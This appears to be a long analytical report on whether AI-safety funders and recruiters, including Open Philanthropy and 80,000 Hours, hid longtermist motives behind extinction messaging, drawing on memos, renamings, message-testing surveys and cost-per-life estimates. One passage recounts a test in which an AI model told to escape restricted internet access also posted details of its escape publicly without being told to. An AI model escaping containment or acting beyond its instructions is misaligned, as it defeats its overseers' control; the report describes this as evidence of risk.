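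In January 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend that Open Philanthropy put at least half of its available money into "long-termist" work. Staff would assess this work by how much it improved the odds of a good long-term outcome for civilisation. He expected much of the most promising work of this kind to be on global catastrophes.

Karnofsky instinctively cared far more about improving the lives of people who will exist anyway than about adding happy people to the future. But he saw a substantial chance, "easily over 10%", that he would eventually change his mind and decide that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would suggest. Multiplying those two numbers favors the far future in every comparison. Karnofsky thought this method would leave Open Philanthropy effectively "all-in" on long-termism, so he preferred to give each worldview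 its own money and its own standard.

In the same post, which also made the case for the far future, he noted that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be justified by its benefits to "the current generation alone". This is the separability claim, which Nanda and Alexander made popular four years later.

Karnofsky also wanted to set aside around 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on exotic reasoning. He thought a version of himself who knew less about AI would otherwise distrust him. He wanted the signal to be costly so that it would be good evidence of his values, though a critic could call this image management. The other board members mostly didn't share this reasoning and were more worried that an organisation with such ambitious goals would deceive itself.

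### The longtermist years

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its leadership along the same lines. Alexander Berger became co-chief executive and took charge of "Global Health and Wellbeing", which included farm animal welfare and scientific research. Karnofsky kept the "longtermist" work on AI and pandemics. Berger's staff tended to judge a grant by how much it improved health or wellbeing, and Karnofsky's by something like how much it "raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future".

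This is better evidence for the motive claim than any of the forum posts, because it describes how the movement's largest funder chose its AI grants, while each post shows only what one member thought. By this test, a grant that would save many people from an AI accident might still score poorly if civilisation would have recovered from the accident.

It is poor evidence of concealment, though, because Open Philanthropy published the test on its own website.

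Two other funders were at least as open about their far-future aims. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Oliver Habryka helped to manage, is named for its aim. The FTX Future Fund, which the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange and his colleagues started in early 2022, said it wanted to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was one of its main interests. It closed when FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy then paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how good a grant now had to be to receive funding, which shows that it still used "longtermist" as a budget category.

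Applicants could find out that these funders cared about the far future. The public mostly heard from their grantees, including the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy named the Center as a grantee and said its own early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks.

### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded efforts to bring more people into longtermist work. In July 2022 she wrote a memo for people attending a retreat, which she published on 2 June 2023, three days after the extinction statement. In the memo, *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023), she argued that people who recruit for work on existential risk should talk more about the risk itself and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She said this was her own view, not Open Philanthropy's.

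Zabel wrote that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was a crux for her priorities "anymore". She thought the most important thing anyone could do was probably to help humanity through the arrival of transformative technology, which she considered imminent, and she no longer needed either philosophy to reach that conclusion.

"Anymore" implies that Zabel once did. Most of her colleagues, she wrote, had become effective altruists before they encountered the arguments about the far future. The dangers then seemed less likely to come soon, or at all, so people needed more philosophy to prioritize them. Since then, AI had advanced quickly and visibly, and more credible people had explained why it might be dangerous. Covid had made engineered pandemics easier to take seriously and had shown respected institutions coping badly. In a note added for publication, Zabel said the progress in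 AI now seemed a stronger consideration than all the others.

Her alternative message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people were being reckless with technology, and that it is noble to try to stop them. She thought this was true, more intuitive and closer to what her colleagues worked on. She asked them to imagine waking up without their memories and learning that such risks might be imminent. She thought it would strike them as overcomplicated to say that the best way to get help was to teach people effective altruism and longtermism first.

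One of her arguments was about honesty. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism when recruiters wanted them to end up somewhere more specific and were fairly confident they would. She also thought this approach left more people surprised and disappointed, because effective altruism looked like an accessible way to be a good person but was sometimes elitist and had moved far from its roots. An official who funded the recruiting therefore agreed with a good part of Gleiberman's complaint about it.

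Zabel's solution, however, was to start with "you might die", the message that critics of AI safety distrust. She thought this was the more candid way to start because it tells people what they will be working on. Critics think it hides why the recruiters want them to work on it. Both could be right, since a recruiter can describe the job openly without giving her reasons for offering it.

One commenter made nearly this point when he wrote that he thought it could also be dishonest to work out how to get people to do what you want "on grounds we don't ourselves find to be the most compelling". He suggested being open about your own views and making clear that you are trying to appeal to people who hold different ones.

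Zabel described her own aim as making the future better for sentient beings, which is broader than ensuring survival. She admitted that this aim could conflict with reducing existential risk. For example, the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and the two goals might be in tension. She said that people who cared only about existential risk would be less helpful than people who also shared her values. MacAskill has the same worry about recruits who agree only for now, but Zabel thought the case for recruiting them outweighed it.

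She wanted a "medium-sized reallocation" for a few years, not a complete end to the old message. She conceded that few people working full-time on these risks had come to the work because of the risks alone, though this seemed less true by 2023.

Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher, said she had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, though she wasn't a longtermist and wasn't sure she was an effective altruist. In her view, a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction, because everyone she loved would be dead either way. To a longtermist, it could matter enormously that some 800,000 people would be left to rebuild.

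Another commenter criticised recruiters over the same difference. If recruiters say they want to stop you and everyone you love from dying, he argued, you might expect them to care about a nuclear war that kills 90% of people. He thought they would then reveal that they worked only on AI and, occasionally, on pandemics that could kill everyone. He didn't object to their talking about concrete dangers, but wanted them either to take these "minor" catastrophes more seriously or to say which causes they were really prioritising.

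Many of the comments were favourable. One person offered some mild criticism, partly because effective altruists have a financial incentive not to disagree with their funders in public. That incentive is also a reason to give the praise less weight.

### Beating bed nets

In August 2022, a month after Zabel wrote the memo, some of the people closest to the funding argued on Twitter about whether they needed far-future reasons at all. They were discussing Lifland's rough estimates of how much good different causes do for people alive today, and Lifland collected their remarks under his post.

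Luke Muehlhauser, who later led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, thought these risks were hard to reduce, especially those from AI. He therefore thought that "valuing future people may be needed, at least to beat bednets", though perhaps not to justify government spending. Governments in rich countries will spend millions of dollars to save one citizen's life, while a malaria charity can save a life for a few thousand. But he added that in many contexts "the best pitch skips philosophy". His example was that humans will stop being the dominant species sometime this century, which he found terrifying and which made him want to throw up.

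I know of nothing closer to the critics' charge in what the funders wrote.

Muehlhauser suspected that concern for living people was not enough to put AI ahead of malaria, yet in the same message he recommended a pitch that leaves out the far-future reason. How bad this omission is depends on the audience. A politician has to decide whether the government should act, and Muehlhauser thought the risk to living people might be enough to justify that. A donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets would be missing a reason that he thought might decide the choice.

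Moskovitz wrote that "merely 4-20X better (without future people)" didn't seem like "a slam dunk argument". He was probably doubting that Lifland had shown a need to count future people, not that work on existential risk was worth funding, since doing four to 20 times as much good is a large advantage. He added that work on pandemics would also prevent a lot of ordinary illness. Muehlhauser replied that he agreed if Lifland's estimates were right, but that they were too optimistic about what the available AI grants could achieve. Berger was also sceptical about tractability.

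The man whose fortune paid for the grants apparently thought that the risk to living people might be reason enough to make them, while one of the staff who advised him on AI had doubts. No single real reason explains all of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI.

### From "longtermism" to "catastrophic risks"

In autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on its Global Catastrophic Risks team, "formerly known as the Longtermism team". Open Philanthropy said it had also renamed Zabel's team, from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The job advertisement gave no reason for the change.

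Karnofsky had already used the new label, "global catastrophic risks", in his May 2016 case for funding work on AI risk, before the organisation had a longtermist team. This makes it less likely that anyone invented the phrase to hide longtermism, but the organisation could still have brought it back for that purpose.

Barnes suspected that they had. In November 2023 he pointed out that several organisations had made similar changes. Longview and Giving What We Can, for example, had renamed their Longtermism Fund the Emerging Challenges Fund. He guessed that the reason was almost entirely public relations, and found it disorienting that the community had gone so quickly from promoting longtermism to "essentially disowning the word". He felt that changing the label without changing the motive was "somewhat deceptive". He thought it was probably bad to sell people on something for one reason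 without being open that you want them to do it for another.

Zabel answered that it wasn't "mostly a PR thing" for her. As evidence, she said she had written her first draft in July 2022, before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so she wasn't reacting to the scandal or to the sudden public interest in AI. She had since come to expect advanced AI even sooner, which made her prefer the new term more strongly.

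This is good evidence about Zabel, but she was explaining her own preference, not the organisation's decision. She also discussed public relations in her memo. She considered the objection that effective altruism had more likeable ideas than existential risk, and replied that the "PR gap" had narrowed a lot and might have disappeared.

Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, also denied that his organisation had changed its wording for public relations. He said it wanted a heading that would suit both donors who cared about future generations and those who wanted to protect people alive today. It would still be happy, he added, to recommend charities that "only make sense from a longtermist perspective". Townsend was candid about this, but the heading could still mislead. A donor who chose it to protect her children might fund a charity that the organisation recommended only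 for the sake of the far future.

Under the new heading, the team described its purpose as reducing the chances of events that could cause "major harm on a global scale", which would include a nuclear war. But its job advertisement did not list nuclear war among its focus areas, which were AI, pandemics, building up the field and research into priorities. That omission fits the complaint that longtermists care mainly about disasters that could kill everyone. It also fits Karnofsky's 2016 criteria, under which a funder might leave out nuclear war because others were already working on it or because money could achieve less there.

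Some of the money went to effective altruism itself. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* describes a grant of about $710,000 in October 2023 for the team at CEA that works with effective altruism groups. Open Philanthropy filed it under growing the community of people focused on reducing catastrophic risk, and gave CEA another $2.36 million under the same heading. A student who joins one of these groups to talk about malaria may not know that its support comes partly from a budget for preventing catastrophes. Zabel had this worry about introducing people to effective altruism first, and the new heading did not resolve it.

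### Coefficient Giving

The organisation has since changed two more names. In October 2025 its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" became "Navigating Transformative AI". According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025), the main reason was that some people wrongly thought it opposed AI or technology in general. Open Philanthropy also said that the vast majority of its AI spending was still meant to prevent catastrophes and that it wasn't changing how it evaluated grants.

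It also hoped to fund more work on the benefits of AI. In a footnote, it said it could have described this as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", but thought a clearer name would suit its audiences better. The rejected description is close to the wide definition of existential risk.

A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it explained that it now advised many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and that people confused it with better-known organisations. It also said that "Open" had become less accurate, because it had once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert but had found this impractical as it grew. Anyone trying to check its reasons therefore has fewer published notes to consult.

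Neither the announcement nor the story behind the name mentions longtermism. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) made an economic case for AI safety, arguing that companies spend too little on it because they gain quickly from making AI more capable while other people bear most of the risk. The organisation still divides its money "across multiple worldviews", and it says that people have intrinsic value "regardless of where they were born". A longtermist would want to extend that principle to when people are born.

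The available 2026 wording is mostly about how soon transformative AI might arrive. A job advertisement from Coefficient Giving describes a "Short Timelines Special Projects" team, which starts projects that would be especially important if transformative AI is close. Another team builds research fields related to "navigating transformative AI" and the wider community concerned with global catastrophes.

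The sums have grown a great deal. In 2023 Coefficient Giving's AI governance programme alone aimed to give away more than $100 million a year. In November 2025 Rosenfeld and maura (2025) wrote in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* that they expected to give well over $500 million to AI and biosecurity that year, at least 60% more than in 2024, and hoped to expand significantly. By then Coefficient Giving had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes.

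### Concealment or a change of reasons

Someone who suspects concealment would say Open Philanthropy adopted longtermism, found the word had become a liability, and stopped using it but kept choosing grants the same way. The unexplained change of heading in 2023, the silence about longtermism in 2025, and Muehlhauser's advice to skip the philosophy all fit this account. Karnofsky's remarks about the press show that the organisation had been thinking about its reputation since 2016.

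The other possibility is that some of its staff needed longtermism to justify work on AI risk when AI seemed distant, and stopped needing it as AI advanced. Zabel's memo is the best evidence for this, because she said so before the events that might have given her a reason to pretend. The 2016 case also supports it, since Karnofsky was already giving weight to a 20-year window. If a disaster is more likely soon, the expected number of deaths among people now alive goes up, so it would be strange if nobody's reasons had changed.

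Both explanations can be true. A person can stop needing the far-future argument, still believe it, and be relieved that she no longer has to defend it in public.

Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have been concealing far-future reasons from 2018 to 2021, when its website said that it judged this work by its effect on the long-term future. The suspicion is more reasonable for the years since 2023. If the reasons did change, some grants, such as those for refuges, should have become less attractive, but the published totals are too broad to show whether that happened. Coefficient Giving could clear up much of the doubt by saying whether its staff still ask how much an AI grant "raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future".

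## What recruits and the public were told

A student considering a career in AI safety is more likely to start with a careers website or a reading group than with a funder's grant criteria. For about ten years, 80,000 Hours has advised people to work on AI, and its pages show how the reasons it gives have changed.

### Ten years of careers advice

An early announcement, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, warned of catastrophic accidents or misuse. It also noted that research on the risks from superintelligent machines received well under $10 million a year.

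By 2020, the far future was prominent in the public case for working on AI. In the notes for a 2020 episode of its podcast, 80,000 Hours wrote that it and many other effective altruists had argued that helping to shape AI could do as much for "the long-term future" as almost anything else. It said these arguments had motivated millions of dollars of donations and many career changes.

Two years later, Benjamin Hilton wrote *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a long profile of the problem for readers who knew the website but not effective altruism. His summary began by saying that machines might outperform people at most tasks, which could lead to extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. He guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He discussed the far future further down, when he rated the scale of the problem and called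 AI the biggest threat to "humanity's long-term flourishing" that the organisation knew of.

By 2024, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* told newcomers first that the next decade could be among the most pivotal in history, and then that AI posed "huge — even existential — risks". In March 2025 the organisation announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence, and that year it replaced Hilton's profile. In *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Qureshi (2025) explained that the old profile's case was mostly theoretical, while the new one could draw on recent experiments.

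The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, opens with the safety researcher Sam Bowman eating a sandwich in a park when he gets an email from an AI model that was supposed to have almost no internet access. Testers had told the model to try to escape and contact him, but it also posted details of its escape on public websites, which nobody had told it to do. 80,000 Hours uses incidents like this to argue that future systems may disempower humanity or drive it extinct. The main text never mentions longtermism or future generations.

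80,000 Hours also argues that losing control of AI could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, because the machines' goals might leave "a void in place of what could've been a flourishing civilisation". In another introductory article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) hopes for a prosperous future that "could even spread to the stars". Torres treats that hope as part of a hidden agenda, but Qureshi states it openly to beginners.

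80,000 Hours' career guide is much more explicit. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* moves from global poverty to factory farming, then to future generations, and finally to AI. It asks whether it would be all right to leave broken glass in a forest if a child would cut her foot on it 100 years later. It argues that most people say no, so they already care about people who don't exist yet. If humanity lasts 100 million years, with one generation per century, there will be a million more generations. The guide calls this concern for future generations longtermism, and uses it to explain why a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people.

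This is strong evidence against the idea that 80,000 Hours hides its philosophy from recruits. But someone who reads only the AI page may not fully understand why the organisation ranks AI first. That page argues that even a 1% chance of extinction deserves serious attention, just as people would want a plane with a one-in-100 chance of crashing to be fixed. This argument supports a serious effort, but the page also gives AI the organisation's highest priority rating and sends readers elsewhere to learn how 80,000 Hours compares problems. The career guide shows that future generations were part of that comparison.

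### What the courses teach first

Effective altruism groups at universities often run introductory reading courses, and in 2022 some organizers thought the courses contained too much philosophy. In a comment on Neel Nanda's post about extinction and disease, one participant wondered whether courses should at least move the readings on existential risk ahead of those on longtermism.

Nanda made a remark in the same discussion that critics could easily cite as evidence. When someone objected that his pitch left out effective altruists who work on other causes, he called the objection fair. He said that most people who write pitches, design courses and give careers advice are longtermists, whose pitches are "optimised for producing more people working on important longtermist stuff". He was "pretty OK" with doing something similar himself to get more people working on AI and pandemics, although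 he would gladly mention other causes when doing so had little downside.

So at least in Nanda's view, recruiters judged a pitch by how many people it sent to causes the recruiters had already chosen. That supports Gleiberman's account of the funnel. But the pitches Nanda criticized focused on moral philosophy, so these longtermists were recruiting people by talking about longtermism.

The participants also disagreed about how newcomers reacted. Nanda had found that many thought longtermism was weird, and he suspected that some who later called themselves longtermists still had doubts but were deferring to what they saw as the movement's consensus. The other participant remembered newcomers accepting at least the weaker version fairly easily, and thought a week of readings clearly belonged in the course if it had a decent chance of making someone's work ten times as useful. They ended up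 close to agreement. Nanda would be happy if courses kept some longtermism, taught it after existential risk, and told students they could work on the risks without accepting longtermism.

A later forum post, *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, describes a very different order in the curriculum of BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses on AI safety. According to the post, the most digestible reading on risks covered discrimination, copyright infringement, the exploitation of workers, privacy, weaker social connections and malfunctioning self-driving cars before reaching what the author called "real risks". The author had more than once met people who had finished the course but seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern at all.

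This is one critic's description of one reading, and the students may have forgotten the later part. But if it is accurate, the course played down the danger that advocates are accused of using to draw people in.

### Prizes for short arguments

In spring 2022 a contest called *$20k in prizes AI safety arguments competition* offered $20,000 for paragraphs and one-liners about AI that would persuade policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. The organisers wanted "sound arguments that AI risk is real and important" and ruled out misleading ones. They expected to divide the money among 20 to 40 winners.

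Most of the entries posted on the EA Forum were about whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone is ready for it, and hardly any appealed to future generations. One compared humanity to an ant colony on land that a developer wants. Another cited forecasts of a 5% chance of catastrophe this century and asked how willing you would be to take a pill from a pile of 100 if five were poison. It described "millions or billions of lives" as being at stake, which refers roughly to the people now alive.

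The Center for AI Safety's *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* announced the results of the contest that August. There had been more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers helped choose about a tenth of them, which the Center released after its staff had checked the facts. The Center also offered another $20,000 for explanations anyone could understand. Less than a year later, it published the one-sentence statement on extinction.

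One reader complained that the contest paid people to persuade rather than to find the truth, and paid for only one side, but granted that it might still be worth doing. The complaint has some force, because a collection of the most persuasive arguments for a conclusion is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is right. But the contest is weak evidence of hidden motives, since someone who feared only for their own children could have written most of the entries. The rule against misleading arguments would exclude an invented probability, but it wouldn't stop a longtermist from submitting a sound argument that wasn't their own main reason.

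### What people like to hear

Advocates can only pick the most popular message if they know which one it is. The funding proposal *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding* pointed out that for years the people arguing about this had mostly been guessing.

The earliest results in this debate come from MacAskill's comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, where he reported that the research organisation Rethink Priorities had found that educated members of the public reacted about equally well to the two ideas. Of the three most successful messages, one used Covid to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future, another warned that the odds of your children or grandchildren facing a disaster were "uncomfortably high", and the third was about a good future for the children of our children's children. None was about AI or the audience's own imminent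 death. They appealed to concern for the next few generations, which is somewhere between fear for oneself and the strong longtermist's concern for trillions of people.

Rethink Priorities published three more pilot studies in November 2024, under the title *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*:

| Sample | What people rated | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,400 US adults | Eight causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial wording | People generally preferred the moderate wording, by a margin that varied a lot between causes |
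| About 2,100 US adults | The names of ideas, their descriptions, or both | Longtermism was unpopular in every form, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well |
| About 1,200 UK adults | Broad ideas and specific causes, with descriptions | AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction came top, and longtermism came last |

In the British study, longtermism was the least popular idea, and the researchers expected about 70% of people to prefer the next least popular, effective giving. The American description of longtermism called the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time", which is very close to the modest definition MacAskill had chosen partly because he expected the public to like it. The description also said that this future might be "hundreds or thousands of years away", and a different wording might have done better. Rethink Priorities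 warned against reading too much into pilot studies that tested so few wordings.

AI safety's popularity in Britain doesn't show that people like hearing about extinction. In the first American study, the moderate wording for AI was about making it safe "through research and regulation", and only the controversial wording mentioned extinction. But talk of extinction doesn't always put people off. The controversial wording for pandemics included "the destruction of humanity", and people liked it about as much as the moderate wording.

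Rethink Priorities had set up six prediction markets, where people bet on the results, and the bettors favoured the wrong answer in four of them. For example, they expected the British public to prefer effective giving over AI safety.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings of extinction more directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wanted to know which warnings about AI would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

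Jobs came first, and children also scored very well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

This method only compares messages with each other, so existential risk could come last and still move many people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. Unlucky wording could have lowered existential risk's score too, although Trippenbach and colleagues thought that the theme mattered more than the wording.

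These tests give the critics some support. Funders and recruiters dropped the word the public likes least, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy adopted the phrase "global catastrophic risk" for its team, a year after MacAskill reported tests in which it was one of the two best-performing terms. But nobody has shown that the tests caused the change, and Open Philanthropy had used the phrase long before 2023.

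The tests also weaken the critics' case. If advocates had simply chosen the most attractive reason, they would have talked about jobs and children. Telling people that AI may kill everyone they know seems to win less support, so an advocate who keeps saying it probably believes it. The tests therefore suggest asking instead whether groups that are worried about extinction campaign on harms that worry them less.

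### Jobs and children first

Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues openly recommend that campaigners begin with things people already worry about. They address much of their paper to readers who already fear an AI catastrophe. They recommend this approach because, they argue, the public avoids thinking about death, underestimates exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

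Trippenbach and colleagues then explain how concern about everyday harms could lead to protection from catastrophes, a spillover they call plausible but not automatic. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots might lead a government to require safety testing before release, independent audits, clear liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules would apply to chatbots that harm teenagers, and regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems.

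Much of this is normal politics. The harms are real, and a parent who campaigns for safety testing because of a chatbot would get something that might protect her child. The plan and its limitations are also public.

Two parts of Trippenbach and colleagues' work are harder to defend. One is about Adam Raine, whose suicide led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so his case may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They conclude that vivid stories of present-day harm are useful for raising the importance of AI as an issue, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice could tell only true stories and still knowingly give people a false idea of the danger.

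The organisers also fear that a campaign could stall at "shallow" measures, such as age restrictions and parental controls, which would "pacify public concern" without giving regulators the powers they need. They would count that as failure, but for a parent who joined because of her child, parental controls might have been the goal. If a politician offered such a compromise, she and the organisers would want different things, and she might not know why.

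In a footnote, however, Trippenbach and colleagues tell fellow members of the AI safety community that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". If that is right, these campaigners' hidden reason is a fear that AI will kill people, not concern for the far future, and they have decided to talk about jobs because fewer people listen to warnings about deaths. The original charge was that advocates use the danger to living people as a cover for something else, whereas under this plan the public would hear less about that danger.

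The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show how many groups have followed it. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?* suggests that the habit is wider. Its author had noticed that people in the more successful organisations were "skittish" about describing their work as stopping AI from killing everyone, in case this put off talented recruits and allies. Some organisations founded by effective altruists were also working on "more mundane and lower stakes questions" to gain credibility, and planned to use their influence against existential risk when better opportunities arose. The post doesn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't check the claim or ask them to respond.

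The author worried mostly that the groups would deceive themselves, because it is easier to "become the mask", in the post's phrase, than to keep remembering that you are wearing one. Someone who replied described how this might happen. An organisation hires people for their connections, and the new staff care more about unemployment. The staff who care most about existential risk leave. By the time the organisation has the influence it wanted, it sincerely cares about jobs and no longer wants to use that influence for its original purpose.

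Advocates could also reasonably complain that critics have left them no acceptable message. Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from discrimination and job losses, but advocates who campaign on job losses may be accused of using workers as a cover. Advocates can best answer both criticisms by saying which harms they are trying to prevent and why they think one set of rules would help with all of them. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this when they urge campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation, though a campaigner could do that without mentioning extinction.

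### Fewer longtermists than expected

All of this assumes that the people behind the messages are longtermists, and many may not be. A survey of about 250 active effective altruists from more than ten cause areas found only lukewarm support for longtermism. The results surprised the people who ran the survey, who cared a lot about AI risk and had hoped for more support, as well as the hundreds of participants who had predicted the results. If effective altruists overestimate how many of their colleagues are longtermists, outsiders who read their forums may well do the same.

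In a comment on his 2022 profile, Hilton guessed that there were up to about 10,000 engaged effective altruists, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 focused on longtermism or existential risk. About 300 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. The estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 combines people focused on longtermism with those focused on existential risk, so it can't show how many cared mainly about the far future.

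The forum post *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* (2023) suggests that many people then working on AI risk and pandemics were "not significantly motivated by the desire to improve the long-term future". It says that these causes had grown and that dangers that once seemed distant had begun to look urgent, so people with different values had come to share priorities. This is an informed impression rather than a count. Testing the claim about motives properly would require asking a large sample of AI safety workers whether they would still choose AI if they stopped caring about distant generations.

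Many of them no longer call themselves effective altruists either. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?* describes a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety. It illustrates the change with a story, labelled as fictionalised, about a retreat held by a former effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name. Three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, where the author would once have expected about 70%. The audience reacted to a talk about earning money to give away as if they had never heard of the idea, and a few were mildly offended.

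Some people defend the change as more honest. They say student programmes had always measured their success partly by how many people went into AI, and the organisers now admit it. The post's author objects that the organisers were supposed to want people to do the most good they could, which for some students might have meant working on animal welfare.

The change means that people who join a group with "AI safety" in its name no longer come expecting to talk about malaria and end up talking about AI. But it also makes the remaining longtermists harder to spot. The author writes that "we actually care about the overall moral value of the long run future", and worries that new colleagues who have never discussed that aim may refuse to support the unpopular things it requires.

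## Whether present lives alone justify the priority given to AI risk

Colleagues who care only about people alive today could still support everything a longtermist wants to spend on AI safety, provided the money saves enough of those people. Effective altruists have a standard way to check this. They estimate what it costs to save one living person by making extinction less likely, and compare that with what a good charity pays to save someone now:

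> cost per present life saved = money spent ÷ (people alive × reduction in the probability of extinction)

Lifland applied this method to AI in his 2022 post. 80,000 Hours had estimated some years earlier that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by 1%. Lifland guessed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He used Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and took "1%" to mean a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save eight million lives on average, at $375 each.

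Lifland compared this with $4,500, the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life through global health work. By Lifland's figures, AI safety was 12 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. GiveWell's estimates have hardly changed since. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists four programmes, including bed nets and vitamin A supplements, that save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500.

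The formula also gives a break-even point. If global health charities can save a life for $4,500, $1 billion given to them would save about 222,000 people. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety must cut the risk of extinction by 222,000 divided by eight billion, which is about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 36,000.

Alexander's $30 million example in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* falls almost exactly at this point. He wrote that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell-style charities could save for $30 million. As with his example of poverty and nuclear war, he doubted that anyone would face this choice. His reasons were that nobody could reliably calculate such small probabilities and that $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk.

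Lifland disagreed. Spending $30 million for one chance in a million is the same rate as spending $3 billion to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and the people proposing a fund for existential risks hoped to achieve that cut for between $100 million and $1 billion. Alexander's unrealistic price was therefore only three times the top of a range that people were seriously discussing. Advocates also could not avoid tiny probabilities, because one day's work by an average safety researcher presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million, and someone still has to decide whether to pay for it.

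### Lifland's table

Lifland made similar estimates for other causes, ignoring future people throughout:

| Cause | Rough cost of saving one life, or the equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Existential risks in general, at the proposed fund's price | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | $4,500 |

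Preventing any of the catastrophes ranks above bed nets, and AI ranks above every other specific cause. Yet Lifland concluded that putting existential risks first was "not a slam dunk" for someone who ignores future people. He described the causes as roughly equal, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100. These estimates are unusually uncertain, so a twelvefold advantage does not settle the matter as it would in most fields.

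The AI figure depends on whether 80,000 Hours meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point, and Lifland couldn't tell which. If it meant a percentage point, the cost falls to $37.50 a life. Lifland and Muehlhauser both leaned towards being more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours. Lifland wasn't sure that past safety work had done more good than harm, apart from bringing people into the field. He also counted every existential catastrophe as killing everyone, although Ord's definition includes some that people survive.

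The pandemic figure is even less reliable. Lifland started from a paper that put the cost of cutting the risk by 1% at $250 billion, or about $104,000 per life saved, far more than it costs to save a life with bed nets. Because the paper called its estimate conservative, he considered costs 10 to 100 times lower and chose the optimistic end. His final figure implies about $2.5 billion for a 1% cut. He said he was assuming the same tractability for nuclear war, but he used $25 billion. If he had used $2.5 billion for both, reducing the risk of nuclear war would have cost about $125 per life saved and ranked ahead of AI.

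Someone who ignores future people could easily rank nuclear war above AI risk. In a Twitter exchange that Lifland collected, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin pointed out that the worst nuclear war might kill one or two billion people, while extinction would kill eight billion. Counting only people alive today, extinction would be four to eight times as bad, so nuclear war would take priority if it were that much more likely or easier to prevent.

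One commenter objected to the table's first row because the proposed fund's price was a threshold for what donors should be willing to pay. If someone proposes that GiveWell fund any charity that saves a life for $500, that doesn't mean such charities exist. Linch, the forum user who had proposed the fund, replied that the figures could still be roughly right, but agreed they needed some adjustment because part of the money would go to helping civilisation recover, which would not save most people. He thought the main disagreement was about how heavily to penalise weak evidence. GiveWell's estimates had taken years of work, while much of his own intuition came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking".

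Animal welfare might beat all of these causes, depending on how one compares a chicken with a person. Lifland's $450 came from an estimate that campaigns for animals do about ten times as much good as GiveWell's charities. One commenter said that estimate compared animals by neuron count, which gives chickens very little weight. Another commenter valued a chicken at twice as much as a human, admitted that most people would find this too high, and concluded that campaigns for better conditions were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund.

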